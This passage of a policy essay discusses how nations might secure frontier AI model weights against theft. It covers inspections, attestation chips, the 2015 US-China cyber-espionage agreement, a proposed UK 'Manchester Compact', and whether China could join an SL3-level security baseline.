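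Inspections can also expose the secrets they are meant to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar fear through "managed access", which lets the inspected country cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Those measures would defeat the purpose of an inspection of the computers themselves.

Inspections would reveal less if outside assessors reported only whether a site had passed, and the Diffusion Rule used a version of this approach. Chips that sign a record of the software they are running could reduce disclosure further, because an inspector could check the record without seeing the weights. However, US companies design most of the chips that could do this, and Chinese officials might not trust them.

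Governments value espionage and have never agreed to give it up. But in September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By late 2018, a senior official of the US National Security Agency had publicly said that China had broken the agreement.

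The 2015 agreement did not cover spying for national security. A frontier model's weights are a trade secret and also useful to an intelligence service, so either side could claim that a theft was allowed. A security baseline avoids part of this problem because it requires data centers to defend themselves, whether or not anyone has promised not to attack. It would depend on a promise only for compelled access, where the host government would have to agree not to use its legal powers to obtain foreign developers' weights.

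Britain has proposed the most prominent new agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the UK will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

Those four subjects do not include weight security. The clause on incidents could still help if, unlike California's law, it covered thefts that have not yet injured anyone. The independent checks could include a site's defenses. Saudi Arabia, India, Indonesia and Brazil belong to the G20, but the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore do not, so the UK would have to invite some of the most important host countries separately. A political compact would also have no penalties unless its members added them in their own law.

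### Which proposals would include China

License conditions exclude China because their main purpose is to keep advanced chips and closed weights away from it. Home-country duties would cover Chinese developers only if China imposed its own. It has reason to do so, because a Chinese company that keeps its best model closed has as much to lose from theft as an American one.

European market rules apply to any developer that sells in the EU, including Chinese ones. No large Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories in August 2025, but the AI Act applies whether or not a developer signs. China belongs to both ICAO and the FATF, so it might join a certification system, but it would probably fail any test that limited the state's access. Members would then have to choose between banning a huge volume of Chinese goods and making an exception that weakened the system for everyone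 else.

A direct agreement with the United States is the most natural way to include China, and the two governments have begun to talk. Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Those aims are in tension, since China has little reason to open its data centers to a country that is trying to limit their growth.

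The US and Chinese governments might agree more easily on protection against criminals and terrorists. Both would lose if a gang stole a model that could help build a biological weapon, and SL3 measures are aimed at such attackers. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop foreign intelligence services, so American help in reaching those levels would make it harder for the US to spy on Chinese developers. A shared baseline would therefore probably stop at about SL3, and it would cover only the models that Chinese companies do not publish.
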